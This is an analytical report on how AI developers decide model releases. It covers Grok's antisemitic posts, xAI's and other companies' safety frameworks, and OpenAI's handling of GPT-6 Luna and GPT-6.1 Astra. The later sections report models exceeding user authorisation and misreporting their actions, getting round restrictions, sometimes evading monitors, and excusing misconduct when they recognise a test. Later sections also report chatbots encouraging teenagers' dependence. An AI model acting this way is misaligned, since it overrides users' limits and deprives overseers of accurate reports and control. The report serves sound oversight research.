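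The "very small percentage" of users Altman described as at risk could still be a large number of people. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed heightened emotional attachment. These estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these states.

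Even so, user feedback exposed the problem with HH. People who complained in April could post the model's actual replies and compare them, whereas the A/B tests gave OpenAI mainly totals of ratings, preferences and use. OpenAI attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback. Written complaints are a poor measure of how common a fault is, because the people who post are not typical, but the complaints can describe a fault that nobody had thought to count.

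A/B tests could detect more of these harms if companies measured different outcomes. OpenAI could keep some volunteers on the old version for three months, give others the new one, and ask both groups about loneliness, sleep and quarrels with friends, as well as whether they liked the replies. The project with MIT showed that nearly 1,000 people will take part in a similar study for a month. A three-month trial would have delayed HH well past April, and it would still be too small to catch the rarest crises. To find those, OpenAI would have to search conversations for signs of distress, as it does now.

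## xAI's written release criteria and Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X as well as in private conversations. When xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025, anyone on X could see the resulting antisemitic posts within hours, whereas much of the harm from OpenAI's GPT-4o update happened in private conversations, where OpenAI was slow to notice it. Six weeks after the change to Grok, xAI published a framework with two numerical limits for releasing a model, neither of which covered what Grok had written.

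### Sixteen hours on X

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over that weekend the company added instructions to Grok's system prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. That answer was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). At least part of the benefit Musk wanted was therefore to get rid of an accurate answer, though there is a reasonable case for a chatbot that will discuss unpopular views.

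A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had mocked children who died in floods in Texas, and on Tuesday 8 July Grok responded with stereotypes about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the supposed problem, Grok named Hitler and wrote that he would round people up and use camps (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and wrote violent rape narratives when users prompted it to. It also claimed to identify a woman in a video and tagged an X account that appears to have had nothing to do with her. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and other members of Congress (2025) complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

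That afternoon Grok stopped posting text. xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness, began deleting posts, and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Poland planned to report the company to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

xAI apologised on Friday and gave a fairly specific explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update had brought back a set of old instructions, and these stayed active for 16 hours. Staff experimented with the instructions to find which ones mattered, and blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another told it to reply like a human and be engaging. As a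 result, xAI wrote, Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforced whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. Dinan and colleagues had described this yea-sayer effect in 2021, though mostly in chatbots that talked to one person at a time.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make clear what role the weekend's instruction played. xAI removed that instruction on Tuesday, yet it isn't one of the three lines the company blamed. Engadget also reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references unprompted, which doesn't fit well with Musk's claim that it had been "too compliant to user prompts".

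### Grok 4 and the return of "MechaHitler"

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, as it had planned to do before the posts. It published no system card with the model. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It covers refusals and deception, along with safeguards meant to make the model more politically objective and less sycophantic.

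Grok 4 soon had a related problem. When a user asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the meme about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". When a user asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the instructions again.

xAI could stop Grok within a day and delete what it had written, so in one sense this release was easy to reverse. But people had already copied and discussed the posts, and the next model found those discussions when it searched the web. A chatbot that writes in public can therefore affect later models in a way that one confined to private conversations mostly can't.

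### What a review could have caught

xAI had already promised to review changes to Grok's instructions. In May 2025 Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change by someone who had got round its existing review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what the company promised in response: further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, publication of the prompts, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

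If xAI's account of July is right, a reviewer who read only the published prompt could have missed the problem, because other code added the old lines. The review needed to cover all the instructions Grok would receive. Even that might not have been enough. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds, and it's hard to predict which sentence will.

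Testing would have been more reliable. xAI could have taken 200 old X threads containing slurs or conspiracy theories, had the old and new versions of Grok write replies without posting them, and asked people to compare the two sets. If the new version endorsed hatred in one such thread in 50, the chance of seeing at least one example would be:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

If the rate were one in 10,000, a test with 200 ordinary threads would have only about a 2% chance of producing even one such reply, so the choice of threads matters greatly. The real rate is unknown, because the count of more than 100 repetitions in an hour can't be converted to a rate without the total number of replies Grok wrote in that hour.

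xAI ran similar experiments after the posts and had found the lines it blamed by Friday, so a test beforehand was well within its ability. It could also have had its filter for hate speech running before the update. And it could have tried the new instructions on a small share of replies first, although each of those replies would still have been public.

Publishing the prompt drew outside criticism, but too late to serve as a review. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the weekend's changes. By then, the old instructions had been active for about nine hours. Rosen and colleagues asked xAI whether any of its pre-update tests covered antisemitism or violence against Jews, and whether there had been warning signs.

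### What xAI's two limits measured

In the 20 August 2025 version of its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) set two acceptance criteria. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries" and have a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK.

The restricted queries cover biology and chemistry and come from an internal set that xAI built with the non-profit SecureBio. If there were 100 of them, a model would pass if it answered four and fail if it answered five. A test of that size would be imprecise, because a model that answered two could have a true answer rate of up to about 7%.

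MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. It would count a model as dishonest if the model correctly answered that a heater had been recalled, but told a customer that the heater was safe after a company instructed it to protect sales. A model that lied in 49 of 100 such cases would meet xAI's limit, which is very permissive for a company that advertises a "truth-seeking" chatbot.

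Hateful text, such as praise for Hitler, falls under neither limit. One limit covers answers to questions about chemistry. The other uses MASK, which wouldn't reliably detect bigotry because a model that expresses the same bigotry with and without pressure is being consistent. xAI also measured sycophancy, the closest of its tests to the fault it blamed for the July posts, but set no limit for it. Its basic refusal policy covered requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm, and a user who asks a chatbot to insult Jews may show no such intent.

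xAI could still release a model that failed a limit. Under "Deployment Decisions", it wrote that for some releases the "expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" identified by a benchmark. Its example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that would help trusted defenders more than attackers. That example is sensible, but xAI didn't restrict the clause to similar cases or explain who would estimate the benefits or how.

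xAI soon made an exception for a different reason. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's explanation that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1 weren't a serious concern because people would mainly use the model for programming. The critic replied that the framework had no exemption for programming models, and that passing such loose tests would be little evidence of safety in any case.

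xAI (2025) kept both limits and the benefits clause when it revised the framework on 30 December, and added reviews of test results and safeguards before release. The limits remained narrow. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, that model refused almost all harmful requests in chat but had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent. Neither limit applied to that result.

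The latest version, from 30 June 2026, omits both numbers and the benefits clause. xAI (2026) now promises to release a model only if each identified risk, and the overall risk, is "acceptable" with a margin of safety. The document refers to risk tiers but gives no figures for them, and it doesn't identify who makes the decision.

The new framework covers more kinds of harm. It adds harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a highly manipulative model in ways that could cause large-scale harm, and mentions damage to fundamental rights. A campaign of hateful posts might qualify. The July posts would fit less easily because, by xAI's account, the company's instructions to Grok were at fault, and no malicious user had to plan anything.

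### Five companies' frameworks in 2026

Other large developers' frameworks also focus mostly on catastrophes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026 version) covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage human control, and AI that greatly accelerates research. It leaves other harms to the company's Usage Policy and research on social effects. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a separate risk review applies to launches across the company.

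OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Ordinary online abuse fails to meet at least the novelty criterion, even if a model produces a lot of it.

OpenAI also tracked persuasion in this framework until April 2025. Reporting on the change, Fortune (2025) pointed out that persuasive ability isn't necessarily dangerous, since researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories. A limit on persuasiveness alone would count that ability as a hazard. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) took up the subject again, as harmful manipulation, in a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws, including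 the EU's Code of Practice. Google DeepMind (2025) also added manipulation to its framework, and described how it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable.

| Company | Harms covered | Persuasive or hateful text | How it treats benefits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Large-scale manipulation | Removed its benefits clause in 2026 | Not named |
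| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Manipulation, in the separate legal document | Asks mainly whether safeguards reduce severe harm enough | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Anthropic | Weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Left to other policies | Explains whether benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
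| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misaligned AI, manipulation | Manipulation in high-stakes settings | Decides whether the risk is acceptable | An internal council makes recommendations |
| Meta | Chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control | Left to other policies | Outlines expected benefits early in development | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

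None of the five frameworks makes hateful text in itself a reason to stop a release. Companies may still consider it. OpenAI, for example, tested gpt-oss for hateful content and promised in 2025 that a model's personality could block a launch. A company that stops a release over toxicity does so under some other procedure, which is usually harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic comes closest to a written risk-benefit review. Every three to six months it publishes a report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The extra scrutiny seems worthwhile, because this argument about marginal risk is the easiest of these arguments to exaggerate. However, the policy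 doesn't require a new report for every release, and it covers only catastrophic harms.

Meta requires an assessment before an A/B test if the new version is likely to be more capable in one of Meta's catastrophic risk areas. An update that only made a chatbot more flattering or hostile wouldn't require one.

### How outsiders scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially without new research.

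The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company combining the best practices would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether a company had committed to anything. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

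These grades measure what a company has written down, so a careful firm with a vague document would score worse than a firm that ignored an excellent one. The researchers also had to use their own judgement, and they worked at SaferAI, where some staff had helped develop the ideal used for grading. Several companies, including xAI, Anthropic and Meta, have since rewritten their frameworks, so the individual scores are out of date.

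Stelling and colleagues warned that when a company changes a commitment without recording and explaining the change, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. This criticism applies to xAI's June framework, which gives no reason for removing the two limits. Anthropic's policy includes a log of changes.

### Adding up the risks

A developer that judges each kind of harm separately can approve a model it would reject if it considered them together. Suppose it allows up to five replies per million in each of four categories: hate, harassment, encouragement of self-harm and dangerous medical advice. A model that produces four per million in each category passes every test. If no reply falls into more than one category, the model produces 16 harmful replies per million, or 160 a day on a service that generates 10 million replies a day.

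In a simple total, an insult would count as much as an encouragement to suicide. The developer could avoid weighting them by keeping a strict limit for each of the worst harms and adding a looser limit for the total.

Testing each category of harm separately can also miss a cause they share. Grok's old instructions called for engaging replies that matched the tone of a thread, and within a day it had produced antisemitic content, sexually violent content and an attack on a stranger. An instruction like that could increase harmful output in four categories at once without exceeding the limit for any of them.

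Both Anthropic and xAI now promise to assess overall risk, but neither policy gives a formula for doing so. Such an assessment also needs a reasonably complete list of harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so their assessments would leave out some harms.

### The gross-disproportion rule

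Safety engineers in Britain often follow a rule that they must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would bring. This differs from both setting a fixed limit and comparing total benefits and harms. An English court set out the idea in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Regulators usually combine the rule with an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce.

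Let C be the cost of a further safeguard, B the value of the harm it would prevent, and k a number greater than one. The operator must adopt the safeguard unless:

C > k × B

In an ordinary cost-benefit test, k is one. Suppose a check on a chatbot update costs $300,000, including the delay, and prevents an expected $100,000 of harm. The check would not be justified under the ordinary test, but the company would have to carry it out if k were five.

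The gross-disproportion rule would close a gap in xAI's old benefits clause, under which the large benefits of a whole model could excuse a risk that xAI could have removed with little effort. The rule applies to each further safeguard instead, so Grok's usefulness to millions of people would not have justified skipping a test on 200 threads. The effort of running that test hardly seems grossly disproportionate to a good chance of preventing the July posts.

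The rule works less well when the safeguard itself hurts users. Suppose a filter refuses 200 harmless requests for every harmful reply it prevents. With k at five, the company must use the filter if the reply is worse than 40 refusals. Without that factor, the threshold would be 200. Some of those refusals may fall on people writing about antisemitism or their own Jewish identity. A developer should probably give that harm the same weight as the harm the filter prevents, instead of discounting it by a factor of five.

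### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgement

The best argument for a fixed limit is that a company chooses it before knowing which product it will have to delay. Outsiders can see when the limit changes, and staff who want to stop a launch can point to a number, whereas OpenAI's testers in April 2025 could only describe a feeling. OpenAI was still using its framework this way in August 2026, when it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its model Astra.

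But a limit can't prevent a harm that its test misses. xAI's limits were precise, yet they would have allowed a model that praised Hitler. A company can also choose a limit that it expects to meet, and then focus on passing the test while an unmeasured harm gets worse.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to rigid standards from the perspective of safety engineering. Engineers in fields such as aviation write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and keep revising it from design until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for concentrating on tests at the point of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during testing. Grok's July failure supports their criticism, since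 xAI caused it by changing the chatbot's instructions long after its release.

Relying on judgement can also be more honest than setting fixed criteria. Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that it was better to be open about such constraints than to keep commitments a company wouldn't follow, but warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic's argument is much weaker for hateful text than for catastrophic risks, because a company can delay a chatbot update for two days to check for antisemitism without letting less careful competitors set the pace.

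For updates like Grok's, a fixed limit on a well-chosen test therefore seems better than judgement alone. xAI could have required that no reply in 200 hostile threads endorse hatred, and asked someone outside the product team to read any borderline replies. It would still have needed judgement to choose the threads and to notice new kinds of harm. If it later wanted to loosen the limit, it could have published its reason before applying the new limit to the next update.

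## GPT-6 Luna released, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 2026

xAI's written limits could not have stopped Grok's antisemitic posts, because neither limit measured hateful text. In autumn 2026 OpenAI knew about faults in two new models and made opposite decisions about them. On 28 September it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had gone beyond what users authorised and misreported what it had done. On 8 October it began giving GPT-6 Luna to people who use ChatGPT without paying, although Luna had done worse than its predecessor on tests for users under 18.

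Astra models are OpenAI's most capable, and Luna is a cheaper, faster model in the same family. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained Luna and a third model, Sol, with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra. It launched Luna on 22 September, but free ChatGPT users kept GPT-5.6 Luna until October.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model.

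Persistence is both a benefit and a danger in an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and the laptop blocks it from deleting a folder. The user wants the agent to try another way if the block is a glitch, but to stop if a colleague locked the folder because it holds the only backup. An agent trained to finish the job may delete the folder in either case, and if it then reports that it removed only temporary files, nobody will notice the loss until they need the backup.

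An Astra model could do more harm than most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That summer, OpenAI agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with stricter controls and later added alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. An Astra model must pass these tests before staff can use it widely as a coding agent.

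GPT-6 Astra had done fairly well on such tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6.1 Astra had lost some of that improvement, OpenAI was already selling a better-behaved model. OpenAI did not say whether GPT-6.1 Astra had failed one of the blocking tests or whether managers had made a judgement based on several results.

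### What the under-18 tests found

OpenAI had introduced its tests for users under 18 two months earlier, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update. OpenAI took some of the most challenging examples from real ChatGPT conversations, including attempts to provoke a bad answer. The tests cover six subjects: sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, and a category for age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

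Press coverage of the October results gives GPT-6 Luna a score of 0.904 on sexual content, against 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The fall on emotional reliance was larger. That test covers roughly whether a model lets a teenager become too dependent on it, and Luna's score went from 0.927 to 0.734, according to 量子位's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, a Chinese technology outlet's account of the 24-page report. If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, as in OpenAI's other content tests, the failure rates are:

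| Model | Sexual content | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, first version | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, October | 9.6% | 26.6% |

Failures on sexual content rose sixfold, adding 80 bad answers per 1,000 test conversations, but only to a little below the level of the first GPT-5.5 Instant. Failures on emotional reliance rose by a smaller factor, about 3.6, but added 193 bad answers per 1,000. The emotional reliance result seems more worrying, partly because GPT-6 Luna did so much worse on it than any of the earlier models here.

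OpenAI's August account of the tests gives no sample sizes, and a small test could produce a fall like this by chance. If each score comes from n separate conversations, the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ becomes statistically significant, by the usual 5% standard, when n reaches about:

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

That works out at about 62 conversations for the fall on sexual content and 27 for emotional reliance. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.810 on eating disorders against 0.635 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences. By the same formula, that gap would have been significant with about 48 conversations. The tests may therefore have been quite small, though OpenAI may also have adjusted for related conversations or multiple comparisons. With 50 conversations per subject, failures would have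 risen from about one to five on sexual content, which could be chance, and from about four to 13 on emotional reliance, which probably isn't.

OpenAI chose difficult cases on purpose, so the scores don't show how often teenagers get such answers in ordinary use.

### The safeguards around Luna

OpenAI also used safeguards outside the model. For people it believes are under 18, it limits exposure to sensitive content, suggests breaks during long sessions and gives parents some controls. In August, it had added a filter to stop graphic erotica from reaching users of any age, after GPT-5.6 Sol's score on sexual content fell from 0.970 to 0.914 in the main tests.

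A filter reduces the number of failures but doesn't by itself cancel a regression. Suppose teenagers have 10,000 conversations a week that are as hard as OpenAI's tests on sexual content. GPT-5.6 Luna would fail in 160 of them and GPT-6 Luna in 960. A filter that catches 90% of the failures would let through 16 with the old model and 96 with the new one, which is still a sixfold increase. To get back to 16, the filter would have to catch about 98.3% of the new model's failures.

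The test scores may already include some of this protection. In August, OpenAI ran its content tests without the outer safeguards, but in September it ran the under-18 tests for GPT-6 Astra with under-18 protections in place. If the October tests followed the September method, fewer safeguards remain to catch the 9.6%.

Filters are probably less useful against emotional reliance than against erotica. A filter can recognise a graphic sentence, but a reply that encourages dependence may contain nothing objectionable. "I'm always here for you" is harmless once, but it becomes a problem when a 14-year-old hears it every night instead of calling a friend.

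OpenAI had released a model with a similar regression before. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, so the failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the fall statistically significant but released the model anyway, reporting that an online experiment had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the simulated and online results differed. This was reasonable if the experiment was large enough, but small online trials miss rare crises, as OpenAI had learned with GPT-4o.

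### Outside tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On 7 October, the day before free users began to receive GPT-6 Luna, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August, is a set of instructions, filters and features for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to teenagers. The institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August and repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all.

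ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and it told teenagers more often than before to talk to a trusted adult. But it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute judged that it should have. The institute requires a score of at least 95% on five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three.

Some results got worse after ChatGPT's teen mode launched. Geoffrey Fowler, who worked on the tests, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was needed, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers before the launch and 23% after it. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. Teen mode may not be the only cause. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, so at least some of the earlier tests probably used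 a different model as well as different settings.

The institute finished testing before GPT-6 Luna reached ChatGPT's chat window, so these findings don't cover that model. But they cast doubt on how much a high score on OpenAI's tests guarantees. GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 0.977 on self-harm for users under 18. A reply that contains nothing forbidden might pass such a test without telling a suicidal teenager whom to call.

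The institute also tested two safeguards outside the model, one of them parental alerts. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent was alerted. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. According to Fowler, OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but the institute had seen them fail well after that.

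The other safeguard is the system that guesses a user's age. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send roughly 1,000 prompts mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the testers to the teen version, even after they wrote that they were 13 and it replied with remarks about being that age. A teenager whom OpenAI treats as an adult doesn't get the stricter rules, which limits what even a perfect under-18 score could achieve.

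The institute found that teen mode handled friendship no better than what came before. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI then replaced the free model with one that did much worse on the company's own test of emotional reliance.

The institute takes money from philanthropists and technology companies, including some whose products it assesses, and says it has full editorial independence. Its tests alone are not enough to justify its call for OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. They show that protections often fail, but a teenager turned away might use a chatbot with no protections.

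### Why the decisions differed

OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour. For Luna, the record contains only the improvements OpenAI reported and the safeguards it described. Any further explanation of why the two decisions differed is inference.

Severity is the most obvious explanation for withholding Astra but releasing Luna. An Astra model that ignores a boundary might break into a company's systems or wipe its files, and the company may never have agreed to deal with the model. GPT-6 Luna is in the "High" category for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". But total harm also depends on the number of incidents. Luna replies to a large share of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, so a small increase in harm to lonely teenagers could add up to more harm than a rare break-in. OpenAI published no estimate of total harm from either model.

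The two faults also differed in how easily OpenAI could catch them with safeguards outside the model. It could filter erotica without retraining Luna. For GPT-6 Astra, it had added monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools outside the company, but OpenAI's tests had found that the model could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. If GPT-6.1 Astra was similar, OpenAI had reason to doubt that monitoring would make up for a less obedient model. This explanation works less well for Luna's emotional reliance score, which a filter would do little to improve.

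Reversibility doesn't separate the cases very well, because OpenAI hosts both models and can withdraw either, though not undo the harm already done.

The benefits may have mattered more. Users already had GPT-6 Astra, so withholding GPT-6.1 Astra deprived them mainly of extra persistence, which had also caused the trouble. GPT-6 Luna made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, refused less and better resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. The new ChatGPT could also build charts and small tools within a reply. Everyone on the free service would get these benefits, including the teenagers whose protection had weakened. But free users also had a working model already, and OpenAI could have delayed the switch for accounts it believed belonged to people under 18.

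Finally, OpenAI may let only some test results stop a launch. Luna improved on the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. One test measures how often a model that has seen a restriction finds another way to finish the task that defeats the restriction's purpose. *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级* (杨, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna did so 15.9% of the time, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and GPT-6 Sol did so 28% of the time, against 34% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Sol even though it got round restrictions in more than a quarter of these tests, which suggests that OpenAI required improvement or set a limit well above zero.

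OpenAI acknowledged doubt about how far these figures reflect real behaviour. It ran the test mostly in low-risk simulations, with the models at maximum reasoning effort and without external controls. The models often recognised that they were being evaluated and excused their misconduct by saying the scenario was artificial. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is at stake is less dangerous than the score suggests, but it may mistake a real situation for a test.

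The most likely explanation combines how severe the possible harm was with whether the tests could block a release. OpenAI created alignment tests that could block a release because of possible attacks on real systems, and it had promised in 2025 to let deception and unreliability stop a launch. In its August card, it described the under-18 tests as a way to increase transparency and gave no minimum score. Two decisions are too few to be sure, and managers may have weighed commercial considerations that they didn't publish. Beaumont notes that the Astra announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under new pressure over safety. A public show of restraint was useful that week, but the safety concern may still have been real.

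OpenAI could require that no under-18 score fall by more than, say, 0.05 from the model being replaced unless a named manager publishes the reason. Both of Luna's falls would have triggered this rule and forced OpenAI to confront them. The tests would need to be large enough that chance didn't trigger the rule too often. OpenAI might sometimes conclude that better answers about health justified a slightly worse score on gore, but parents and researchers could then at least see its reasoning.

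### What independent scientists wanted

The scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the Astra decision but didn't want to rely on OpenAI to make more decisions like it. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it great news that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had decided. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision one small step and argued for enforceable, government-led rules instead of general talk of slowing down.

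Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd to debate the matter, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is persuasive for a fault as basic as ignoring a user's limits. It is less useful for deciding how often an agent must overstep those limits before it should be withheld, because every current agent sometimes does, and OpenAI had already released some that did. Baronchelli also observed that the information OpenAI had released didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

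Outsiders could debate Luna using scores reported to three decimal places, but they had little more than a description of Astra, the model OpenAI thought too risky to release. Publishing Astra's results would help other developers recognise the same fault and let researchers judge whether OpenAI's bar for release was too low or too high. A company has less reason to prepare a full system card for a model it isn't selling, so an outside body would probably have to ask for one.

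Baronchelli also warned about groups of agents. Research by Baronchelli and colleagues found that the number of agents interacting can change how they behave, so testing each one alone cannot always predict what the group will do. An agent that oversteps once in 1,000 tasks might look acceptable by itself. In a team of 500 such agents doing one task each, at least one would overstep about 39% of the time even if they acted independently, and agents that copy each other could do worse.

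### Other restricted models, and GPT-6.2 Astra

Like OpenAI, Google limited a powerful model in 2026, but it restricted Gemini 4 Argon rather than withholding it altogether. In November Axios reported that some staff thought unreleased models were unsafe to release. Outsiders can't easily judge such opinions without seeing the tests behind them, though GPT-4o's testers had been right. Companies announce nearly every model they release but not every one they shelve, so outsiders can't calculate how often safety concerns stop a launch.

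OpenAI kept releasing other models after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covered a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. Among other things, the tests covered whether Terra respected warnings, avoided deceiving users and declined to exploit a planted opportunity to cheat. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, 50 days after the Astra announcement, and covered GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It also included a test for deception and a section on how OpenAI had used the two models internally.

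The documented change is therefore a new model that went through further testing. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI fixed the cause of the earlier fault. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem, and asked for evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. OpenAI had already used one way of getting such evidence when it tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. It took half of the attacks from a program it had not used in training. A similar test for GPT-6.1 Astra's fault would give its successor unfamiliar tasks with boundaries it had never encountered, then compare the successor's report of what it did with a complete log.

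## China's content test before public release

OpenAI decided for itself whether to release GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Astra, and it published no pass mark for the under-18 tests on which Luna got worse. In mainland China, a company can't release a chatbot to the public until the government accepts it. The official test limits how often the chatbot may give a harmful answer and how often it may refuse a permitted question.

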